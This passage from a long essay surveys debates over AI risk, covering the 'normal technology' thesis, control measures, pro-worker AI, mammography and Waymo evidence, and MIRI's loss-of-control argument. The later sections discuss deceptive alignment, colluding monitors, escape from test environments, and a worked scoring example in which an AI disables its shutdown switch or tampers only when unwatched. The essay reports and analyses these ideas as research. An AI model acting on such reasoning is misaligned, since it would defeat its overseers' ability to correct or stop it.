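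Use has grown since these old surveys, but the two sides still count different things. Alexander counts people who use the tools, while Narayanan and Kapoor count the decisions people hand over, which is closer to what a loss of control would require. Radiology shows how much the two can differ. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has hired 55 percent more radiologists since 2016, when Hinton said people should stop training them.

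Olivia Helens (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts most of the argument about speed but denies that it settles anything. In her view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, but it is little evidence about the technology or the world in 50 years. A gradual transformation can still differ in kind from every earlier one, because AI does some of the thinking that earlier machines only helped people do. Her point applies especially to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Slow institutions would give people time to notice it but would not by themselves reverse it.

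### Ability and power

In Bostrom's scenario, intelligence leads to dominance. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the important step, so they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools give them the power to alter the planet's climate.

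On this view, loss of control would happen in two steps. AI systems would gain power as they became more capable, and the powerful systems would then slip out of human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on ensuring that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first step by limiting the access and resources people give AI systems.

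They also doubt that AI will become more capable than people using AI. They think few important tasks are like chess, where computers beat people because the game rewards fast calculation. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions. They argued that chance limits success in both fields and that people are already close to the limit.

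Alexander sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should lie at the human level. He writes that in 1980 professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available, but selected "superforecasters" and then teams of them have since done better. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never treated human ability as fixed, since better data and tools, including AI, make people better forecasters too.

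Helens thinks this makes the claim true by definition, because any advance in AI also counts as an advance for people who use it. Chess players once made a similar claim. For years after a computer beat him, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a machine together would beat the machine alone, but by about 2013 the person was adding nothing. She also points out that AI overtook people at predicting protein shapes, a task that does not depend on speed.

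She believes that both predictions are already failing. When she wrote, AI had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and was about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute projected that it would catch up by mid-2027. The prediction was that AI would not clearly surpass people, so matching the best forecasters would not refute it, but would come close. Her evidence on persuasion is less direct. She cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than human debaters were, but people give up little by changing their opinion in a debate. She also mentions cases in which people harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These are very serious and closer to the prediction, but they do not show whether AI is better at such persuasion than people are.

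### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say that discussions of control focus on two extremes, in which developers either rely on alignment and let the model decide what is safe or have a person approve every action. They expect the second to fail in most settings, because the person either approves everything without looking or works too slowly to compete with less careful rivals.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI with methods that engineers already use for other dangerous or unreliable systems. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a set limit, just as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices collapse. Designers can make an agent's actions reversible, auditors can examine a system before its release, and monitors can call in a person when something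 looks wrong. The paper predicts that a growing share of human work will be this kind of supervision.

They do not reject alignment, but they think a model often lacks the information to behave safely. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. They would rely on the same kind of defence against an AI with bad aims of its own. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they consider.

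Alexander agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. But he compares using them against a much more capable AI to using a good password against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still work hard to check whether their own employees are loyal. He therefore wants developers to avoid building an AI with hostile aims.

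Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be given important work. Helens replies that people have already given AI consequential work, including in the US armed forces. A system might also behave well in tests and badly once it had power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

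That last point depends on whether the AI doing the checking is trustworthy. If it is, the defenders gain as AI improves. Alexander worries that the models on both sides could be misaligned and might then cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. So even a strategy built on outside controls needs either some well-aligned models or checks that do not rely on AI.

### Competition

Firms might also drop such controls to move faster. Helens observes that many people at the leading laboratories think the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to build a well-aligned superintelligence before anyone else does, so caring more about safety gives them more reason to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying, but Helens answers that a model could be dangerous without being generally error-prone, since a single failure could be enough.

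The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats races of this kind as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. The essay attributes these outcomes partly to safety. It adds that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced to build unsafe nuclear power stations, because an accident harms the country that allows it.

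They give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and neither the market nor regulators stopped them. When a car crashes, people know which company made it, but researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds have done. AI companies could resemble either carmakers or social media companies. An agent that deletes a customer's files would lose its maker business, while a hidden flaw that many products share might not hurt any company's sales until it was too late. The essay also excludes military AI, where secrecy and rivalry between states are greatest. Alexander considers this a serious gap, since the US military buys its AI from the same companies that serve the public, which gives the government a reason not to restrain them.

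### Systems that nobody has adopted yet

The argument that institutions will set the pace is weakest inside the companies that build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy a technology, so the speed of invention matters less. But a model that broke out of its test environment could do damage before any customer used it. They regard such an escape as a form of misalignment and would again rely on defences elsewhere, such as secure networks and infrastructure, which can stop intruders from any source.

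Alexander adds that the laboratories are skilled users of AI, face little regulation, and can use a new model in their own research at once. If this sets off recursive self-improvement, the slow adoption of AI by hospitals will not have delayed it. He expects a company with a superintelligence to use it on the remaining bottlenecks to adoption, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

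In their 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor said that Alexander had mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer him point by point. They did not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the limits on AI's power lie largely outside the system, in laws, budgets and people's decisions, and a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. This argument works well against the idea that a better model automatically gains power, but less well against Alexander's suggestion that a very persuasive system would try to win over the people who maintain those limits. The prediction about persuasion is therefore very important. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

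That concession was originally in the footnotes, but Narayanan (2026) has since repeated it in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The position in November 2026

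In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation based on four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and that resilience, now the most neglected, should be central.

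Much of this was already in the 2025 essay, but the call for "dramatic institutional change" and the attention to self-improvement are new. The three researchers now take self-improvement seriously enough to test it, although expert reviewers rejected the papers produced by the first AI agents they set to do open-ended research. The researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share that expectation and therefore want to slow AI down. At the bottom right are people who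 treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The new organisation belongs at the top right, among people who take both seriously, where its founders say few others work.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast at the top left says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone at the bottom right answers that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second person is correct but should go on to ask whether trials could be quicker, what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing by computer simulation, and how regulators might change.

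This programme is in some tension with the reassurance of 2025. If slow institutions give society time to adapt, speeding them up reduces that time. Reformers would have to work out which delays protect people, and the sepsis tool suggests that this is not obvious from how slow an institution is.

To deal with the risks that remain, the 2025 essay proposes resilience, which it defines, using an existing definition, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It recommends acting in advance so that a shock does less damage. Some of the measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be: a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, duties to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Alexander supports several of these and considers the two authors "75% allies".

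Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander about further measures, including releasing models openly and encouraging competition among developers and even among regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if only a few companies may build powerful AI, a single flaw or theft could affect everybody, as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Windows. They admit that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Alexander doubts that spreading AI among many developers helps in an emergency. He writes that a government that wanted to cut off terrorists' money would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

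Policy also cannot make every AI failure recoverable. A country can restore its power grid after an AI failure and learn from what went wrong, but after a permanent loss of control, people would have no chance to apply the lesson. Only preventive measures would help against that outcome, such as securing networks and screening orders for materials that could go into biological weapons.

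## The case for directing AI toward social benefit

Secure networks and screened orders protect people against AI that already exists. In 2015, Littman asked what AI people should build in the first place, which assumes that they have a choice. An engineer can use a new method to do a person's job or to help that person do it better, and the choice depends on funders, customers and the engineer's own idea of success rather than on the method itself. On this view, it is a mistake to treat ever more independent machines as inevitable, whether one fears them or looks forward to them.

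### Replacing people or extending them

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) set out this position a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its seven co-authors include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Michael Jordan, who dismisses superintelligence as a science-fiction term. They object to an aim they find in the mission statements of the leading laboratories, which is to build machines that work without people and outperform them at nearly everything. They do not object to the techniques of AI, many of which they consider useful.

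They argue that this aim concentrates power even if nobody intends it to. When a laboratory judges a machine by what it can do alone, any human help makes the result less impressive. The clearest success comes from putting as much money and as few people as possible into one system, so a very small group ends up directing a very large investment. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model, for which Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. They calculate that the investment per employee was roughly the same as in 1975 at Gosplan, the agency that planned the Soviet economy.

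A tool that extends what people can do leaves more of the decisions with its users. Siddarth and colleagues give personal computers, the internet, Wikipedia and video conferencing as examples. Video conferencing lets people talk to each other from far away without imitating any human ability.

Social media companies maximise clicks and viewing time, which Siddarth and colleagues note are poor measures of the profit a customer will bring over a lifetime. Companies use these measures because an optimising program needs a number that is easy to collect. Siddarth and colleagues accept that incentives matter, but this weakens the objection that the profit motive is to blame and that firms would use the same methods for better ends if doing so were profitable.

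Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Siddarth and colleagues thought the pursuit of general AI was wasteful and doubted that "general intelligence" was a meaningful goal. General-purpose models have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, so the charge of waste is much weaker. The charge of concentrated power is, if anything, stronger, because control over a system matters more when the system works. A tool made to connect people doesn't always spread power either, because its owners can later use it for other purposes. Siddarth and colleagues list social networking among the technologies that grew out of the tradition they favor, yet they also hold that Facebook's pursuit of engagement helped fuel genocide in Myanmar.

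### Tasks, wages and new work

Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, explain why the choice matters for wages. They treat production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and the economists call this displacement. Technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming, a skill that would have been meaningless a century ago. They call this reinstatement. Automation may also make production cheaper and so raise output, which increases pay for the tasks people keep.

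A small example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that 100 workers and some machines produce goods worth $10 million a year, and that every task earns an equal part of that income. Then:

average wage = output × people's share of the tasks ÷ number of workers

| | People's tasks | Machines' tasks | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | $10 million | $60,000 |
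| Machines take over 10 tasks | 50 | 50 | $10.5 million | $52,500 |
| People also gain 25 new tasks | 75 | 50 | $10.5 million | $63,000 |

In the second row, automation makes the economy 5 percent richer and the average worker 12.5 percent poorer. Output would have to rise by 20 percent for the wage to stay at $60,000. So workers lose most from machines that are just good enough to replace them but add little to output. Siddarth and colleagues conclude that matching human performance is about the worst target a developer could choose, because a machine far below that level replaces nobody and one far above it brings large gains.

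Siddarth and colleagues report that in the United States displacement and reinstatement of workers roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Over the next 30 years displacement accelerated, reinstatement slowed, and the share fell. They cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality. These figures show that automation can continue for 40 years without reducing labour's share, but they don't show that choosing different technology could restore the balance. Unions were also strong in the earlier period, and governments pursued full employment. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge such causes but consider the direction of technology most important.

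Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson updated the account in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and they sort technologies into five kinds: those that make workers more productive, improve machines, automate tasks, let less trained people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is pro-worker in every case. Letting novices do expert work, for instance, can help the novices but reduce the value of the experts' training.

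They illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. One imaginary product puts cameras and sensors on a worker's helmet and gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain a plane. Another uses a trained mechanic's photographs, notes and diagnostic data to recommend tests, fill in paperwork and produce practice cases. Either product might get an airline's planes flying again, but the first makes a mechanic's training worthless, while the second makes it more useful.

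Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at assisting than at automating because it makes mistakes. An automatic system has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to correct it, while a stethoscope can help a doctor without being perfect. They think companies still build too few assistants, because firms see more profit in automation and many AI researchers see machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal. Their proposed remedies range from tax code changes to property rights in workers' expertise.

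The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for more equal outcomes but was annoyed by the paper, and he writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he still did not know what the term meant after reading it. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from an American think tank, adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effects on jobs, and that no plan from Washington can do so neatly. This objection has force in the case of the mechanics, because much of the same software could guide a novice or advise an expert, so an airline might buy the assistant and use it to hire cheaper staff. But governments can influence how firms use a technology without designing it. American rules, for example, already require uncertified mechanics to work under a certified one, which makes the screwdriver product less attractive.

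The task-based account faces a harder problem because it relies on people being better than machines at the new tasks. If AI learned new work as fast as people did, machines would take the 25 new tasks as well. People would then do 50 of the 125 tasks, and the average wage in the example would fall to $42,000. The argument from AI's mistakes also weakens as AI becomes more reliable. So creating new tasks defends against gradual disempowerment by keeping people necessary, but this defence is weakest in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

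### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI has done some good comes from a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed 105,934 Swedish women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each set of breast images, which is the standard method. In the other, AI software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

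Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of the women without cancer got a clear result, so AI did not increase false alarms. The cancer news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that, in interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of 12 percent, or about one cancer for every 5,000 women. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. But Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI raised interval cancers by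 more than 20 percent, and they could rule that out.

The higher detection rate could also come from finding cancers that would never have made the patient ill. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding any additional cancer at screening raises it. That explanation is less likely here because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in growths that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. None of these measures shows whether fewer women died.

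### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Its crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers because the company had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the comparison fair. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They started with 977 incidents from several operators between 2021 and 2024 and dropped about a quarter, such as those in car parks or with a person driving. They then read each remaining report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. Only 22 percent of the incidents met that standard.

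Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate for human drivers in the same four cities as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent. The difference in crash rates varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

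In more recent figures, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the company would expect of people driving the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it works from federal crash reports, and outsiders can check which ones it counted.

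Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because they are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger in it, and a crash is less likely to hurt anyone if one of the vehicles is empty. Overall, 28 percent of driverless crashes led to injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars thus explain about 42 percent of the gap, but they don't explain why Waymo crashes less often.

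Neither the IIHS comparison nor Waymo's own includes freeways, and Waymo has had trouble there. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department barred the company's cars from freeways from 11 November after three drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but Waymo cars had kept entering such zones after the company tried to correct the problem. Waymo has also restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it reviews its performance. The same week, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a federal inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which could lead to a recall.

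Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in these ways. The software does not get drunk or tired, which prevents many ordinary crashes, but it can misread an unusual scene that most drivers would understand. Because the cars run the same software, they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the successes have in common

Breast screening and driverless taxis have three useful features. The task is well defined, so people can recognise a failure. Somebody measures an outcome that matters, such as missed cancers or injuries, and compares it with what people achieve. Somebody is also answerable, since radiologists still read every image and a regulator could take Waymo off the freeway within days. The sepsis tool had a well-defined task too, but the measurement came years too late.

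These features do not depend on whether a system replaces people or extends what they can do. Waymo replaces the driver completely. The Swedish software helps radiologists find cancers but also removes a large part of their reading work. Siddarth and colleagues praise AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does something computers were already better at and gives medical researchers more to work with. Many valuable uses of AI will not fit their ideal so neatly. A city, for example, might reasonably welcome safer taxis and still worry about what happens to taxi drivers.

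General-purpose AI can also be given a narrow task. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, to sort thousands of crash reports into types, and checked its answers against separate federal data on where each vehicle was hit. In 26 crashes the data showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. The operators had written the reports, and the model tended to follow their version of events. Jang therefore used the federal data for that part of the analysis. Without that independent data, the model's errors would have made self-driving cars look better than they were.

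### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many people who want to direct AI toward social benefit think that talk of extinction hinders that work. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Critics also say that talk of extinction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss future machines than the biased software they already sell.

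Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

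In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect, and people in every group compared considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

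Sympathy for the doomsayers is unlikely to explain the result, since Hoes announced it on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points this out and argues that worry about one AI risk usually adds to worry about others.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget present harms, but they do not settle the whole dispute. They recorded opinions in the first half of 2024, immediately after people had read a few headlines. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Littman's complaint in 2015 was about the direction of research, and surveys of the public cannot show whether money, talented researchers or legislators' time moved away from other problems.

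### Keeping the tools and stopping superintelligence

People who fear loss of control can accept nearly everything in the case for beneficial AI. Bostrom signed the hopeful open letter of 2015, and most people who share his fear want better cancer screening and safer roads. Many would keep narrow tools and ban only work on superintelligence. Hospitals could keep using a program that reads mammograms under such a ban, because it cannot write code, deceive its supervisors or copy itself to another computer. Those who fear loss of control would add that good uses of AI do not protect against a dangerous system that somebody else builds. Waymo's crash record is good evidence of how safe its cars are, but it is almost no evidence of what a far more capable agent would do.

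Work on socially useful tools overlaps with work on general AI. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, but it came from a company whose co-founder wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The mechanic's assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues imagine would need broad knowledge and the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which developers now get from general-purpose models. A ban on superintelligence could leave today's general models in use and forbid only much more capable ones. Society would then lose whatever benefits the stronger models would have brought. Somebody would also have to decide how capable is too capable, and governments might not be able to enforce that limit.

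Even so, the two camps agree on more than their arguments about distraction suggest. Siddarth and colleagues want researchers and funders to turn away from autonomous general intelligence because they think the goal is badly conceived and concentrates power in a few companies. Many of the people who expect it to end in disaster want the same, because they think the companies might achieve it.

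## The case that people could lose control

*The Problem*, an August 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out that fear step by step. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at MIRI, reviewed the essay and made much the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a month later. The argument has four premises: AI's abilities will not stop at the human level, very able systems will pursue goals, training does not reliably give them the goals their developers intend, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Many people who fear a loss of control give much lower figures because they are less sure of one or more of these premises.

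### No ceiling at the human level

MIRI's case for the first premise rests largely on physical differences between computers and brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. AI can also help design its successors.

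LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor would all accept that AI can keep improving, so the dispute is mainly about what happens near the human level. MIRI claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. In the comments beneath *The Problem*, a critic objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if "doing Go" meant playing at a professional standard. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. The critic was not satisfied with milder wording, because a few years of roughly human-level AI would change the whole situation by giving people warning and capable systems to help with safety research. The critic thought three years at that level would make a takeover about three times less likely. The defender doubted that anyone would use the time well.

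### Goals without desires

MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it responds to whatever its opponent does with moves aimed at winning. A system that can complete a project lasting months must likewise detect obstacles, change its plan and carry on. MIRI therefore thinks that goal-directed behaviour comes with the ability to do long and difficult work, which companies are trying to build and sell.

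People who get in the way of a machine's goal are one more obstacle to it. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person blocking the path is the same kind of problem as a wall.

This premise is convincing for persistence within a task, but less convincing for aims that outlast the task. A builder can be determined to finish a house and still go home afterwards, and the chess program Stockfish stops playing after checkmate. The premise is stronger for jobs with no natural end, such as running a company or defending a network, where an interruption next year would count as a failure.

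In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that *On The Adolescence of Technology* reviews, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disputed the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal. Models that learn from human writing might have a mixture of aims, as people do. But that mixture would protect people only if it included some concern for them that held when it conflicted with the other aims.

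### Goals that training did not intend

Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous number of values inside a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting the trained network what it will pursue in a new situation. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing the right thing to reward, and inner alignment is getting the system to adopt that goal rather than another that earned the same rewards. Inner alignment failed in the agent that learned to visit the coin's old location.

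MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected humans for having surviving descendants. But they did not come to want that above all else. They came to like things such as sweet and fatty food, which served that purpose well until people invented junk food. Current training also relies heavily on people or other AI models to rate a system's answers. MIRI expects this to fail when the system proposes solutions that people are not clever enough to judge.

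MIRI thinks tests would not distinguish a safe superintelligence from a deceptively aligned one that behaves well while it waits for a chance to take over. Developers would find out which they had only when the system got a real chance, which MIRI calls the "first critical try", and they might not survive a mistake.

Commenters disagreed about whether methods that work on a weak AI would also work on a strong one. One defender of MIRI's argument compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Lessons learned over years with a harmless baby dragon have to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. A critic replied that things often do keep working in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that MIRI would need to say which differences between a weak AI and a strong one would make the methods fail. The defender answered that many things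 would change at once, and that even careful researchers would notice or imagine only some of them beforehand.

The critic agreed that the danger is serious if an AI is actively deceiving its testers, because people would then miss the problem in exactly the cases where a takeover would succeed. But the critic saw no reason why methods that had prevented such deception in weaker models should stop working just when takeover becomes possible. For example, if developers fixed reward hacking, and the fix kept working as models slowly improved, it would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. That is a reasonable standard, but developers have not met it, because they have not yet fixed reward hacking in current models.

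### Why the wrong goals would be lethal

As in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people die mainly because the machine uses the resources they need to live for something else, much as crabgrass dies on a construction site. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, so the first would have a reason to remove them. If self-copying machines spread quickly enough, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

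MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would hold them back, just as a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. It expects them to rely on simulation, test rarely, and prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work faster than factories. Marcus would still want an explanation of how this could lead to everyone's death.

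Some economists' reasoning suggests that an AI might prefer to keep people as partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. Once people had cars, they stopped needing horses and turned many of the surplus animals into glue. The example shows that past usefulness is no protection, but it is less useful as a forecast because people, unlike horses, own factories and command armies.

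Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who take the danger seriously, describe another way the premise could fail. States seek power but don't usually obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners' welfare. An AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. Even a slight concern for people might lead it to spare them if doing so barely hindered its goals. Whether it would have that concern depends on training, so the fourth premise is only as strong as the third.

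### Why many goals lead to the same means

The argument relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, so nobody has to guess what a superintelligence would want. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a similar case in 2008. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The shared intermediate goals include staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping the same final goal, since a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody replaces that goal with another.

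A scoring rule can favour a system that prevents its own shutdown even if the rule does not mention survival. Suppose a system scores 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it first disables the switch, it loses 0.01 points for the time and effort but is sure to finish, so its expected score is 0.99.

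The developers can add a penalty for tampering. Disabling the switch then brings 0.99 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.09 makes it better to leave the switch alone. More generally, disabling the switch pays when:

chance of shutdown × value of the task > cost of disabling + chance of detection × penalty

| Situation | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch, before any penalty | Penalty needed to reverse the choice |
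|---|---|---|---|
| The case above, with certain detection | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.09 |
| Operators detect one attempt in ten | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.90 |
| The task is worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.99 | above 0.99 |
| The chance of shutdown is 1 percent | 0.99 | 0.99 | anything above 0 |

In theory, a large enough penalty for tampering works in every row, and a system that faces little risk of shutdown has little reason to resist it. But developers cannot write the penalty into a finished model. They can only punish tampering in the situations that come up during training, and the model learns something that fits those situations. It might learn not to interfere with its operators at all. Or it might learn only to leave that kind of switch alone, which would not stop it from copying itself to another computer. It might even learn to tamper only when nobody is looking. These lessons could all produce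 the same good behaviour in training.

Another idea is to give the system the full score of 1 if it allows itself to be shut down. It then has no reason to resist shutdown, but if its task is hard, it can gain by provoking its operators into switching it off.

The example assumes a system that calculates expected scores and picks the option with the highest. A trained model might not work like that, because rewards shape its tendencies without necessarily making it maximise anything. The calculation shows a pressure that training can create, but we need experiments to find out how strongly a real model responds to it.

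### Philosophers who doubt that machines would seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strong claim that a system would seek so much power that humanity loses its own, and that none of the leading defences establishes this. The owner of a restaurant would find a second one useful, but that doesn't give her a reason to seize the city's food supply, which would be costly and might fail. The switch example supports only the weaker claim that power is useful, since it shows a system protecting its ability to finish one task.

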